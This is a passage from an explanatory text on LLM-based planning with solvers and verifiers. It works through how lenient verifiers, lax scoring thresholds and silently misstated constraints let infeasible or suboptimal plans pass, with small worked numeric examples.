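A verifier that misses some violations can bring the trade-off back. Suppose that 30% of a model's plans are feasible, and that the verifier wrongly accepts one in ten of the others because it omits a hotel tax. The wrongly accepted plans are then 7% of the total, and a user who takes the first accepted plan gets an infeasible one 19% of the time. If the user instead draws ten plans and takes the most valuable accepted one, and the wrongly accepted plans are always worth more than the feasible ones, the chosen plan is infeasible 52% of the time. With fifty plans, this rises to 97%. Searching harder for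 quality makes overruns more likely, as it did for the buyer with uncertain costs.

A scoring program can also be too lenient by design. In the full system that Nimasha and colleagues describe, a plan that exactly meets the budget scores 90 out of 100 for cost, and the score falls to zero once the overrun exceeds 30%. The program accepts a plan that scores at least 60 on every measure and 75 overall. If the cost score falls linearly as the overrun grows, the program can accept a plan 10% over budget, so it does not enforce the budget as a hard limit.

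The silent formulation failures mentioned earlier are harder to notice. In a sample of programs that ran but gave a wrong plan or none, Amonkar and colleagues found that most of the errors were wrongly stated constraints, such as treating a start time as an end time. Their system asked the model for a correction when the program crashed or found no plan, but not when the plan was wrong. Some programs contained no constraints because the model had worked out an answer in its reasoning and written it into the code. In those cases the solver adds nothing, and a user can't check the answer by reading the constraints.

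The direction of the mistake determines whether a verifier can catch it. If a model enters the four-item buyer's budget as 110 instead of 100, the solver chooses A + B + D, and a verifier that knows the real budget rejects it. If the model enters 90, the solver chooses A + B, which passes every check, but the buyer loses 14 points without knowing it. To detect that loss, someone has to compare the formal problem with the original request, which is easier when the formal problem is a short list of costs and limits than a long program.
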